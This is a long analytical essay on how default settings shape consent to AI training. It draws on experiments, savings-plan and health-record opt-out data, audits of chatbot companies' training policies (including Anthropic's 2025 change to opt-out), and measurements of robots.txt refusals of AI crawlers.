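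One experiment had no time limit, which is closer to ordinary life. The default made no difference overall, with donation rates of 50% and 48%. But people with donation as the default gave more often than others among those who decided in less than 1.6 seconds, and less often among those who took longer than 3.9 seconds. Hurried people may rely on defaults, or accepting a default may be quicker than changing one, in which case the speed is a result of the choice. The light bulb experiment by Dinner and colleagues found no such link between decision time and the default's effect, but even its quick deciders took about 20 seconds.

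People might plausibly give two seconds of attention to a consent box that appears while they wait for a chatbot's answer. But they can usually take longer, and the 10-point figure applies to people who could take longer.

### Chatbot controls that nobody opened

People often keep a default because they overlook the choice or put it off. Most of these experiments rule out both reasons, because participants saw the question and had to deal with it before moving on. Users can miss or postpone a training switch inside a settings menu, so laboratory figures may understate the effect of a default there. This is one reason to also look at rule changes across whole populations.

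*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes a study in which ten computer science students used a copy of ChatGPT's interface for ordinary tasks, such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The documents contained names, addresses and social security numbers, and the students did not know that the study was about privacy. The interface had one switch for model training and another for the chatbot's memory, both behind the profile icon, as in the real product. In the first session, none of the students looked for or used either switch.

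In the second session, one to four days later, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing certain personal details. It listed the details, offered to disguise them and gave shortcuts to the two switches. Eight students now explored the switches and five used at least one. Four opted out of training and two turned off memory, including one who did both.

The reasons varied. One student who opted out trusted the promise and stopped disguising personal details. Another opted out but doubted it would make much difference. A third said she would opt out, but left training on after reading the explanation beside the switch, which followed OpenAI's wording. A fourth was content to leave it on after using the panel to remove most of the sensitive details. That student kept the default deliberately, but a log of settings would look the same for someone who had never opened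 the menu.

The first session is good evidence that these students' failure to opt out was not a decision to share. They were experienced users with technical training, and most used ChatGPT daily or several times a week. The second session is harder to interpret. Everyone saw the panel in the second session, and no comparison group did two sessions without it. The panel also warned of a risk, pointed to a remedy and saved students the trouble of looking, so the effects of these can't be separated. Of the eight who explored the switches, half opted out of training, but with so few people the true proportion could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The details at risk were invented, so students may have been less careful than they would be with their own.

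### Whether offering an opt-out puts people off

A company might worry that drawing attention to a training switch would scare users. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*. They recruited 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each participant considered four of nine controls, one at a time, imagining a new chatbot that offered each one. Participants rated whether the control would make them more or less willing to use the chatbot than if it did not exist. The training opt-out was described as a control over whether conversations "are used to train the chatbot's AI model".

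The odds of a higher rating for willingness to use the chatbot were 69% lower with the training opt-out than with a button for deleting conversations. The opt-out also ranked last of the nine controls on how protected people felt. Because these comparisons are with the delete button, they do not show that an opt-out is worse than no control at all. The paper's coefficients imply that at least half of typical participants would say the opt-out made them more willing to use the chatbot, and no more than about one in eight would say it made them less willing.

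Many participants did not understand the control. Some wondered whether training affected only their own chatbot or everyone's, and some feared that their words would appear in a stranger's conversation. Others understood the control and resented it. Twenty-four people saw the switch as confirmation that the company could profit from their distress, and being able to refuse did not entirely make up for that. About a third of all participants doubted that privacy controls in general would work as promised.

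Those reactions give a company a reason to keep quiet about training, besides the data it would lose when people opt out. They also suggest that explaining training more clearly might not make users more comfortable, since some of the discomfort came from understanding it. However, Kwesi and colleagues measured what people said about imaginary chatbots. Only 14% of those who rated the training opt-out said they had used one in their own emotional conversations, so most were judging something unfamiliar. People who say in a survey that a switch makes them uneasy may still use the chatbot as before.

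### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares an opt-in rule with an opt-out rule for AI training. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues kept training on by default throughout and varied how visible the switch was. Kwesi and colleagues described a control without telling participants its default setting. The size of the default effect on training consent can therefore only be guessed, and the experiments on surveys and organ donation do little to narrow the range.

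An AI company could test this cheaply by randomly assigning new accounts to one of three groups: training switched on in the settings, training switched off in the settings, or a question at sign-up with neither answer selected. The wording would have to be positive and identical across groups, because negative wording such as "Do NOT notify me" can itself affect choices. If around half of users agreed to training, about 1,600 people per group would give a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. A company with a large chatbot could recruit that many new users very quickly.

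The company should then wait some months, because outside the laboratory defaults work partly by letting people put off a decision. It could then show everyone their current setting with a plain explanation and ask them to keep it or change it. If many people in the first group switched training off, the fact that they hadn't done so earlier would have been poor evidence of what they wanted. If few did, the company would have much better grounds than it has now for saying that its users don't mind.

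## Whole populations under opt-in and opt-out rules for data and savings

Employers, Apple and two governments have each changed a default for large numbers of people at once. Most of these people could miss the choice, put it off or hear about it on the news, as they could with a chatbot's training switch. But nobody randomly assigned people to the old and new rules, so researchers have to compare people before and after the change, when other things may have changed too.

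### Retirement saving

The best-known case is the American company that Madrian and Shea studied in 2001. New employees used to have to sign up for the company's 401(k) retirement plan. After the company began enrolling them unless they refused, 86% were in the plan, compared with about 50% of those hired in the year before the change. The earlier group had had longer to join, which may be why a later review by Choi, Laibson and colleagues put the gain among new employees higher, at 48 percentage points. Participation across the whole company rose by only 11 points in fifteen months because the new default did not cover people hired earlier.

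People enrolled in a savings plan do not necessarily have more money at retirement. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. A projection from employees' first year in the job, which assumed that 85% would accept the yearly increases, suggested that the defaults raised saving by 2.6% of income. When the researchers included what happened after that year, the increase was 0.6% of income, 77% smaller than projected.

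Part of the gap closed because employees who had to sign up for themselves often did so later, and then raised their savings rates faster than those enrolled automatically. Many employees also turned down the yearly increases. In 21 plans, 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was about 60% in a larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard, so it varies a lot between employers. Many employees left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions. Employees who left a job withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

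Strictly speaking, only the late joining and the refused increases show a default effect fading, because cashing out undoes savings that the default had already produced. The estimate comes from only nine firms and assumes that people who leave join an employer with the same plan and behave the same way there. Even so, a researcher who measured only the first year would have overestimated the lasting gain by a factor of about four.

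Employees can also reject a default savings rate that is too high. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a plan that set aside 12% of income unless the employee chose otherwise, far more than the defaults in earlier studies. A year after being hired, 75% of employees had opted out of that rate.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Until April 2021, Apple let apps track iPhone users across other companies' apps unless the user opted out (*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*). Since then, each app has had to ask first. If the user refuses, the app loses access to a number that identifies the same person from one app to the next (*Goodbye Tracking?*, 2022). *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a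 move from opt-out to opt-in, and adds that users can block these requests entirely. For users who haven't blocked them, the rule works more like an active choice, because an app that wants to track them has to ask. Far fewer people would presumably agree to tracking if it were off by default and the switch sat unmentioned in a menu.

Two weeks after the change, only 13% of users worldwide had allowed tracking, according to TechRadar's *Barely any iPhone users have agreed to app tracking in iOS 14.5*. The analytics company Adjust reported rates of 16% in May 2021 and 25% in 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*, and 38% by early 2026, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Adjust Report*.

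It is hard to say how much of that rise comes from people changing their minds, because Adjust does not follow the same people over time and apps may have become better at choosing when to ask. Published rates also differ by source. IT Brief UK reports figures of just under 51% for France and 47% for Germany from AppsFlyer, another company that measures app advertising. Some of the difference may come from who is counted, since the rate will be higher among people who saw the question than among all iPhone users.

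The wording of the question also matters. Apple requires other companies' apps to ask for permission to "track", but its own apps use a different prompt about personalised ads. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed 11,000 American and British adults one prompt or the other. Agreement was 12.4 percentage points lower with the prompt for other companies' apps, so the wording partly explains the low rates. Apple, which wrote that prompt, competes with these companies for advertising, and *Goodbye Tracking?* cites reports that its share of advertising on iPhones grew greatly after the change.

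### Health records in England

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) can use confidential patient information for research and planning unless the patient registers a national data opt-out. Patients have been able to opt out since May 2018, and NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* says they can do so in an app, online, by phone or through a GP practice. Opting out doesn't affect a patient's own care.

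On 12 May 2021, the government launched a plan to collect GP records in a central database, with 23 June as the deadline for opting out. Campaigners urged people to opt out. About 107,000 people did so in May and nearly 1.3 million in June, according to Kelly, in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, calculate that the share of patients who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97% in June. The default stayed the same in both months, but by June many more people had heard about it and had a date to act by.

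Figures in *Questions of trust?* (Hutchings, 2023) and Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* show that the share has hardly changed since.

| Date | Patients opted out | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2021 | 2.77% | Tazare and colleagues |
| End of June 2021 | 4.97% | Tazare and colleagues |
| 1 November 2021 | 5.39% | Tazare and colleagues |
| October 2023 | 5.4% | Hutchings |
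| 31 May 2026 | 5.62% | Understanding Patient Data |

The refusal rate among people in their forties more than doubled in June 2021, to 6.04%. By the end of that month, refusal rates ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. Tazare and colleagues found no clear link between refusal and poverty, but Hutchings, using figures from July 2023, found that the rate was about a third higher in the least deprived areas than in the most deprived. Hutchings suggests that people in poorer areas may be less aware of data sharing. If so, their lower refusal rate is weak evidence of what they want.

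A smaller rise came in 2026, amid news coverage of Palantir, the American company behind the NHS's Federated Data Platform, which connects information from across the health service. Health minister James Frith told MPs that opt-outs had grown by about 60,000 in four months (The Next Web, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, 2026). That is about 0.1% of England's population. The platform's announcement in 2023 had led to about 20,000 opt-outs.

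Understanding Patient Data surveyed 1,279 British adults in May 2026, and a third remembered seeing stories about Palantir. Of those, 41% said the stories made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out. That is about 14% of all adults, more than a hundred times the share who actually registered a new opt-out.

One reason may be that many people think they have already refused. In the same survey, 27% said they had opted out, although the official figure was 5.62%. Another 36% did not know they could, and 21% were unsure. The survey covered people aged 16 and over across the UK, while the official rate is for England and includes children, but these differences cannot explain a gap this large. Most people who believe they have opted out are apparently still sharing their data, so it would be a mistake to count them as content with the default.

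Opting out may do less than people expect. It does not cover information used for a patient's own care, and a ministerial answer to UK Parliament (2026) describes the platform as a way for staff to co-ordinate care. Opting out because of Palantir may therefore leave much of what the platform does unchanged.

If about 5% of people refuse, the organisation collecting the data loses little of it. Tazare and colleagues give the example of a study with an 80% chance of detecting a change in the rate of a rare cancer. If 5% of patients opted out at random, the chance would fall to 78%. Tazare and colleagues worry more that people who opt out differ from people who don't, which could distort the results in ways researchers can't measure. medConfidential (2026), a campaign group for medical privacy, argues that opt-outs have no material effect on research.

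### Health records in Australia

Australia switched My Health Record, an online summary of a person's medical history, from an opt-in rule to an opt-out rule. The system was opt-in when it began in 2012. In May 2017, the government announced that every Australian would get a record from mid-2018, and it later gave people a period in which to refuse. That period opened on 16 July 2018 and was due to last three months, but the government extended it twice, to 31 January 2019, according to the OAIC's *Annual report of the Australian Information Commissioner's activities in relation to digital health*.

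About 6.1 million people had a My Health Record from the opt-in years, according to Government Career's *My Health opt-out counted*. iTnews' *Millions opt-out of My Health Record* reports that 2,517,921 of the 25,459,544 eligible people had opted out when the opt-out period closed. The share of eligible people with a record was therefore due to rise by 66 percentage points, from about 24% under the opt-in rule to 90% under the opt-out rule.

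That figure is a rough estimate of the default effect, because the two rules applied in different years and publicity was much heavier in the second period. The 6.1 million may also include people the government enrolled automatically during opt-out trials. Still, the estimate suggests that about two-thirds of Australians had no record under the opt-in rule and did not refuse one under the opt-out rule.

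The extensions made a large difference. Pulse+IT's *Opt-out rate for My Health Record just over three per cent* reports that about 900,000 people had opted out in September 2018, and that a Senate inquiry heard four in ten people still did not know they would get a record. The New Daily's *My Health Record opt-outs top 2.5 million as service moves to evolving* (2019) puts the count at about 1.1 million in October, when the period was originally due to end. If the government had kept its first deadline, it might have recorded a refusal rate of a little over 4% instead of nearly 10%, and taken that as a sign of much broader support.

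### News, deadlines and the passage of time

Refusals can rise very quickly when an issue is in the news and people have a simple way to act. England's monthly count grew about twelvefold in June 2021. News coverage without a deadline had much less effect in 2026, when many of the people who cared most had probably already opted out. None of these cases combines heavy publicity with a difficult way to refuse, so we can't tell from them how much the ease of refusing contributed. The trials of prepaid postcards for joining retirement plans are better evidence that an easier process matters. An AI company can't reliably predict from opt-outs in a quiet month how many users would opt out if training were getting heavy news coverage.

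Over time, the gain from savings defaults shrank and agreement to tracking on iPhones apparently grew, but the refusal rate among patients in England rose by less than a quarter of a percentage point between November 2021 and May 2026. A likely explanation is that employees and iPhone users face the choice repeatedly. Employees change jobs or get a yearly increase, and iPhone users install new apps that ask. Patients who have ignored the opt-out are not regularly prompted to reconsider. A training switch in a chatbot's settings is more like the patient's choice, so its default effect could last much longer than the effect on savings did.

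### Why AI training is different

An employee who regrets being enrolled in a savings plan can stop contributing and, after leaving the job, withdraw the money. Australians can cancel their health records, and 300,000 had done so by February 2019. Removing data from a trained model is much harder.

Researchers trained Foresight, an AI model that predicts people's future health, on NHS data from 57 million people in England, after removing names, birthdates and addresses. They excluded people who had opted out of sharing their GP records, but ZME Science reports that this opt-out did not cover other sources, such as hospital visits, and that nobody can remove an individual's record from the trained model. According to DESIblitz, NHS England said other opt-outs did not apply because the data was "de-identified". Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*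 reports that NHS England later paused the project after doctors' representatives said they had not known it used GP data.

The early effect of a default matters more for AI training than for savings, because a company may keep the benefit of data it collected before a user opted out.

The stakes of AI training are also harder to see. Employees can see a pension contribution on their payslips, and most patients can imagine a stranger reading their medical records. A chatbot user usually cannot tell whether a conversation was used for training or how it changed the model. Fewer people might therefore refuse AI training than refuse to share health records, even if just as many would object once they understood it.

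## Audits of chatbots: what happens to conversations unless the user objects

Researchers audit chatbots by reading a company's terms and trying its controls, because neither they nor users can see which conversations the company trained on. An audit records what happens to conversations by default, how users can refuse and what a refusal covers.

### Twenty-eight documents from six developers

King and colleagues at Stanford audited Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies' chatbots have nearly 90% of the American market, and ChatGPT alone has more than half. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected whatever the sign-up screens, chat window and settings linked to. That gave them 28 documents, which they coded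 by hand using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. A second team member reviewed each person's coding.

| Developer and chatbot | Trains on consumer chats by default | Clear way to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Apparently, judging by a notice in the chat window | Not specified |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, after a change in autumn 2025 | Yes |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Unclear |
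| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" in the middle column means that the company's policy allows it to train on chats. Many of the policies say only that the company "may" use conversations, and King and colleagues assume that a company trains on them unless it says otherwise. That assumption is sensible for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it doesn't establish how much of the data any company has used.

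Google's entry is unclear because the audit is inconsistent. King and colleagues write that Google and Meta "do not share clear routes to opt-out", but their summary table lists a way to opt out for Google. The text and tables also differ on whether OpenAI trains on uploaded files and whether Amazon accepts users aged 13 to 17. These may be slips, or they may reflect how hard the companies' documents are to interpret, since King and colleagues found it challenging to answer their own questions from them. The details about any one company need checking against its own pages.

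The finding about scattered policies is more certain. In nearly every case, a secondary document described data practices that the main privacy policy left out. OpenAI's six documents included a data processing addendum and four help pages. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, and the researchers found its only statement on the subject inside the Nova chat window. Most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary documents, so a user who reads every such email could still miss a change in how a company uses chats.

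Companies may collect more than conversations for training. In May 2025, Meta's terms covered posts, photos and captions from its other products, but not private messages. Microsoft's terms covered data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with its adverts. Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files and was the only one of the six companies to describe removing details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training.

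The companies also differed in how they handled teenagers' chats. Microsoft said it did not train Copilot on data from signed-in users under 18, and Anthropic did not accept users that young. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. King and colleagues found no separate rule for teenagers at Amazon, Meta or OpenAI and concluded that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default.

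### Consumer and business accounts in 2026

OpenAI still trains on consumer chats unless the user opts out, according to the help pages it updated in the second half of 2026. Anthropic now does the same. Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots use consumer conversations for training by default. The audit's findings on Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are older. Several of the six companies changed their policies during the research, so the details may be out of date, particularly for Copilot and Gemini.

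By default, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' conversations. OpenAI applies this exclusion to its workspaces for companies, universities and healthcare organisations. Anthropic applies it to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and use of its API, including through Amazon's or Google's cloud service. The rule for Claude Code therefore depends on the account. Anthropic may train on sessions from a personal Pro account unless the programmer refuses, but this consumer rule does not apply to a programmer doing similar work under its commercial terms.

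The difference between consumer and business plans is even larger for people who connect other services to a chatbot. On ChatGPT's consumer plans, OpenAI may train on information from connected apps such as Gmail or Google Drive while the training switch is on, according to Notebookcheck's August 2026 guide, *ChatGPT*. On business plans, it does not by default.

King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system. A large company with lawyers to read the terms has its conversations kept out of training by default, while an individual without a lawyer has to find a switch. The business default shows that OpenAI and Anthropic can run a chatbot without training on every customer's conversations, although businesses' preferences may not match those of individuals because businesses have trade secrets and duties to their own customers.

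Paying for business software does not always keep a customer's data out of AI training by default. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, an anonymous blog critical of AI companies, says that the workplace software company Atlassian trains on customers' work by default and offers a full opt-out only to enterprise customers.

### How Anthropic changed its default

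Until autumn 2025, Anthropic's policy, unlike those of the other five companies, was to train on a user's conversations only if the user had "explicitly opted in". On 28 August 2025, it announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of Claude Code through those plans.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as "giving users the choice" to let the company use their data. New users would choose during sign-up. Existing users would see a pop-up and could postpone the decision until a deadline, after which they would have to make a selection to keep using Claude. The deadline was originally 28 September. Anthropic later moved the policy's effective date to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, and the announcement now gives 8 October as the deadline too.

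Anthropic's pop-up had a prominent Accept button and a smaller training switch already set to on, according to *Anthropic Sets Sept. 28 Opt-Out Deadline to Train Claude on Consumer Chats*, Particle.news' summary of press coverage. A user who pressed Accept without touching the switch agreed to let Anthropic train on their chats. In *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the law firm Goldfarb told its clients that Anthropic could now use their data by default and that they had to opt out if they objected.

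The pop-up was therefore not an active choice, but it differed from a switch buried in a menu because every existing user had to respond to the screen to continue. It was closer to the online survey experiments with "Yes" already selected, where the default effect under positive wording ranged from under 5 to about 30 percentage points. However, participants in those experiments saw a direct question, while Claude users saw a notice about new terms that included the training switch. More Claude users may therefore have clicked through without noticing that they had a choice.

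Under the new terms, the training setting also determines how long Anthropic may keep a conversation. The limit is five years if the user allows training and remains 30 days if the user refuses. The five-year period also applies to feedback on Claude's answers. Anthropic says that it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, does not sell users' data and will not use deleted conversations for future training.

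The change covered new chats and any old ones that a user resumed. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* says that the data Anthropic may use includes "the entire related conversation". Someone who returned to a long conversation from early 2025 to ask one more question could presumably have made all of it available for training, even though they wrote most of it under the opt-in rule.

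In its announcement, Anthropic said it wanted the data mainly to detect harmful use, such as scams, while flagging fewer harmless chats, and to improve the coding, analysis and reasoning of future models. When TechCrunch asked what had prompted the change, Anthropic pointed to the same announcement, according to *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025). Loizos hinted at other motives.

Anthropic's two reasons explain why it wants conversations, but not why the switch started on. Anthropic was already interrupting everyone, so the usual objection to active choice, that it interrupts people, did not apply. It could have shown the same window with nothing selected without burdening users further. Starting the switch on mainly adds the conversations of people who would not have agreed if they had been required to choose.

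A better argument for the opt-out rule is that volunteers are unrepresentative. Scammers, for example, are unlikely to volunteer their chats, so a system trained only on volunteers' chats might miss them. But scammers can also opt out of training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that Anthropic may still process conversations flagged for safety review after a user opts out, so the company keeps some access to the chats most relevant to misuse under either rule.

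Wheeler, writing for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that Anthropic also emailed users about the main changes. That is more notice than people get when a company edits a help page. Still, Anthropic could replace the old default itself because it wrote the terms, whereas American banks had to persuade customers to leave the overdraft default. In response, King and colleagues recommended that lawmakers require companies to get users' opt-in before training on their chats.

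### What refusing costs

A sludge audit lists everything a person must do, know or give up to get an outcome, and assesses whether there is a good reason for each requirement. The table presents this audit for ChatGPT's original training switch, its current one and Claude's.

| Cost of refusing | ChatGPT, April 2023 | ChatGPT, late 2026 | Claude, since autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | A switch in account settings | Six actions on the web, four in the phone app | A switch in the 2025 pop-up, or in privacy settings |
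| Login | Yes | No, but a signed-out choice applies only in that browser | Yes |
| Reason demanded | No | No | No |
| Features lost | Saved chat history | None | None mentioned |
| Past conversations | Not stated | Not covered | Deleted chats left out of future training |
| Feedback buttons | Not stated | May send the whole conversation into training | Anthropic stores the whole conversation |

The first column shows how a company can discourage refusal without adding steps. When OpenAI introduced its switch in April 2023, turning off training also kept new conversations out of the history sidebar, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023). Anyone who wanted to return to old chats therefore had a reason to allow training, whatever they thought about privacy.

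Users could refuse training and keep their history, but only by filing a request on OpenAI's separate privacy portal. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* describes that route as hidden in the documentation and says the company did not promote it. OpenAI later split the two functions, so users could turn off training in the settings and keep their history. Li (2025) complains in *ChatGPT forces users to compromise on privacy* that users who opt out needlessly lose functionality, which fits the original switch better than the current one.

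Separating the training setting from the chat history setting made opting out of training easier without changing the default. It also gave OpenAI a natural experiment. If opt-outs rose sharply afterwards, many users had been allowing training to keep their history, not because they were happy to share their conversations.

Users still have to know a lot to understand what ChatGPT's training switch does. Notebookcheck's guide lists seven kinds of data or activity and says whether the switch covers each one. Only new conversations are fully covered. Some of the other items, such as deleting uploaded files, concern storage rather than training, and a user could easily confuse the two. Notebookcheck itself seems wrong to say that conversations with OpenAI's support service can be used for training even when the switch is off, since OpenAI says this happens only if training is enabled. If a reviewer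 can get this wrong, ordinary users probably will too.

King and colleagues argue that the switch's label, "Improve the model for everyone", makes refusal seem selfish and presents the company's interest as the public's. A label such as "Use my chats to train AI models" would tell people what the switch does without their having to open a help page.

Users can also keep individual conversations out of training. OpenAI does not train on ChatGPT's temporary chats, though it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Anthropic does not train on Claude's incognito chats. This suits someone who is happy to share most conversations but not one about an illness. But the user has to decide before typing and gives up the saved record. If the user later saves a temporary chat in ChatGPT, it becomes a regular chat under the account's usual training setting.

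Some of these drawbacks have a reasonable justification. A company can't easily undo past training, so an opt-out may have to apply mostly to future training. A rating also means little unless the company can see the rated answer. But that doesn't justify training on the entire conversation because a user who had opted out gave one answer a thumbs up. OpenAI could ask for permission at that moment, or use the rating only to assess the answer.

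### Meta's objection form

In 2025, Meta gave its European users a form for objecting to AI training and described it as easy to find and use. This is an opt-out approach, since Meta may use the data of anyone who does not send the form. Companies that use this approach in Europe usually claim a "legitimate interest", a legal basis for using personal data without first getting consent. King and colleagues found that every company in their audit that mentioned European data protection law relied on legitimate interest. It is for courts and regulators to decide whether Meta could lawfully do so.

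Meta describes its objection form as easy to find and easy to use, and these claims need different tests. Testing the first would require Meta to report how many users saw the notice and how many of those opened the form. Testing the second would require it to report how many people who opened the form completed it. Even if both claims were true, people would need to understand what Meta planned to do with their posts before they could decide whether to object.

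An objection sent through a form is also harder to check than a setting. A user can look at a switch later to see its position, but someone who submits a form has to rely on the company's confirmation and may be unsure whether the objection covers another account or a later change in the terms. A good audit would therefore count the steps needed to object and also track what happens to the objection after it is sent.

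### Reports that ChatGPT's switch turned itself back on

Audits usually check a setting once, so they can miss later changes. In September 2026, users on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, reported that they had turned off ChatGPT's training switch and later found it on again. The AI Downside describes one user who had noted when they turned it off. Another said they had turned it off the week before, and a third said they found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Other users, several of them in the European Union, said theirs had stayed off for months or years.

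An OpenAI employee replied that the company takes "painstaking care" to respect people's privacy, but did not explain the reports. Separately, the developer Edoardo Contente argued that offering both an in-app switch and a request form on the privacy portal made it seem as if using only one might not work. OpenAI's Thomas Sottiaux called that "flatly false" and said that either was enough.

The reports do not show how often the switch changes, or whether it changes by itself. People who found it on had more reason to post than people who found it off, and some may have misremembered their earlier setting. OpenAI saves a signed-out user's choice only in that browser, so some people may have turned training off while signed out, then signed in and found their account's switch still on. That would not obviously explain a change after resubscribing. The AI Downside found no evidence that OpenAI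 was deliberately turning the switch back on.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by opening a few hundred accounts in several countries, turning the training setting off and recording each week whether it was still off. They would update the app on some accounts, change the subscription plan on others and do neither on the rest. If the setting came back on mostly after an update or a plan change, a software fault would be a likely cause.

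Even an accidental reset would matter, because opting out again covers only new conversations. Suppose a user checks the switch every six months and it resets at a random time in between. On average, it would be on for three months before the user noticed, and OpenAI could use the conversations from those months.

### The missing refusal rate

Audits record settings and steps, but they can't show how many people refuse. King and colleagues give no refusal rate, and neither do OpenAI's or Anthropic's pages on their training settings. Apparently none of the six companies has published one. King and colleagues write that most users will not opt out unless the company prompts them clearly or makes it easy. They base this on general research about defaults. The experiments and rule changes make it plausible, but nobody outside the companies can say what share of chatbot users refuse.

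It is also hard to check from outside whether a company honours a refusal. A researcher could plant a distinctive invented fact in conversations with training switched off and test whether a later model reproduces it. If it did, that would be strong evidence that the company had used the conversations, but a negative result would prove little because models don't retain everything in their training data.

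Anthropic probably has the best data on the default effect. It knows what share of users had opted in before August 2025 and what share left the switch on in the pop-up. Among people who used Claude under both rules, the difference between those shares would roughly show how much the new default and the pop-up together changed training consent. Anthropic could make this comparison more useful by also reporting how long people spent on the screen and how many later changed their minds. Leaving the switch on after reading the notice for a minute is a much clearer sign of consent than pressing Accept after a second.

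## Measurements of the web: who sets a site's refusal of AI training

A website's refusal of AI training is in a public file, usually robots.txt. Researchers can download these files by the million and count the refusals, whereas only the AI companies can count the chatbot users who refuse training. It is harder to find out who put a refusal in a site's file.

Refusals of this kind are recent. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a new way for sites to state their terms to AI companies, describes an audit by Longpre and colleagues (2024) of the sites behind several large collections of training text. In April 2023, almost none of these sites had robots.txt rules against AI crawlers. A year later, such rules covered more than 5% of the text, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Lawenda reports that Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5%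 of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains.

Most of those 2,000 domains are run by staff who know what a crawler is, but the owner of a small shop may never have opened the site's robots.txt file.

### Tracing refusals on 3.4 million sites

Lawenda started from lists of domains recorded by Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the web and gives the copies away, often to AI developers. The lists covered Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. In October 2026, Lawenda's crawler visited every listed domain, and 3,445,751 sites responded. The crawler collected each site's robots.txt, the tags on its home page and a few less common files that can contain the site's terms.

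Most of the refusals took one of two forms. In the older form, robots.txt names an AI crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and closes the whole site to it. The newer form is a Content Signal, a line Cloudflare introduced to specify what companies may do with a page after fetching it. With "ai-train=no", a site refuses training but leaves the page open to visitors and crawlers. Lawenda did not count rules that close a site to every crawler, because they are not specific to AI.

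Lawenda then sorted the refusals by where they came from:

- **Platform defaults.** The file matches the template of a company that writes the refusal unless the owner changes it. The companies were the shop platforms Shoptet and IdoSell and the German hosting provider PixelX.
- **Platform options.** The file matches a template whose refusal the owner has to switch on, as at Cloudflare and Squarespace.
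- **Copied files.** The file matches no known template but is identical to one on at least one other refusing site, perhaps because both owners used the same plugin.
- **Individual files.** This group contains everything else.

As a check on the count, a language model labelled 300 sites without seeing Lawenda's results, and agreed with them on whether the site refused in 299 cases. The sorting is less certain, particularly for the individual files. The labels suggested that software, rather than a site's owner, had written 43% of them.

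### A small share of sites, and a few companies behind them

Only 45,837 of the sites, or 1.3%, refuse AI training. The rate ranges from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Platform defaults produce 78% of the refusals on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak list, compared with 15% to 20% on the other three lists.

The difference between defaults and options is very large.

| Platform | If the owner does nothing | Share of its sites that refuse |
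|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Poland | The site refuses | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary | The site refuses | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt | The site does not refuse | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | The site does not refuse | 0.19% |

Most refusals on the Czech and Slovak lists are therefore delegated consent, and the owners of many sites that don't refuse may not have made a decision either. It is unsettled whether a platform's default legally counts as the owner's decision.

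### The Czech default

Shoptet's template produces 78% of the refusals on the Czech list. Without those refusals, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to Germany's.

That calculation assumes that none of these merchants would have refused without the default, which is slightly too strong but barely affects the result. The Shoptet shops that refuse make up about 3% of all Czech sites on the list. If 2% of those merchants would have switched on a refusal themselves, which is near the top of the range for Cloudflare's option, the Czech rate without the default would be 0.90% instead of 0.84%. Since 60.3% of Shoptet shops refuse, the 3% figure also implies that Shoptet runs only about one in twenty of the listed Czech sites.

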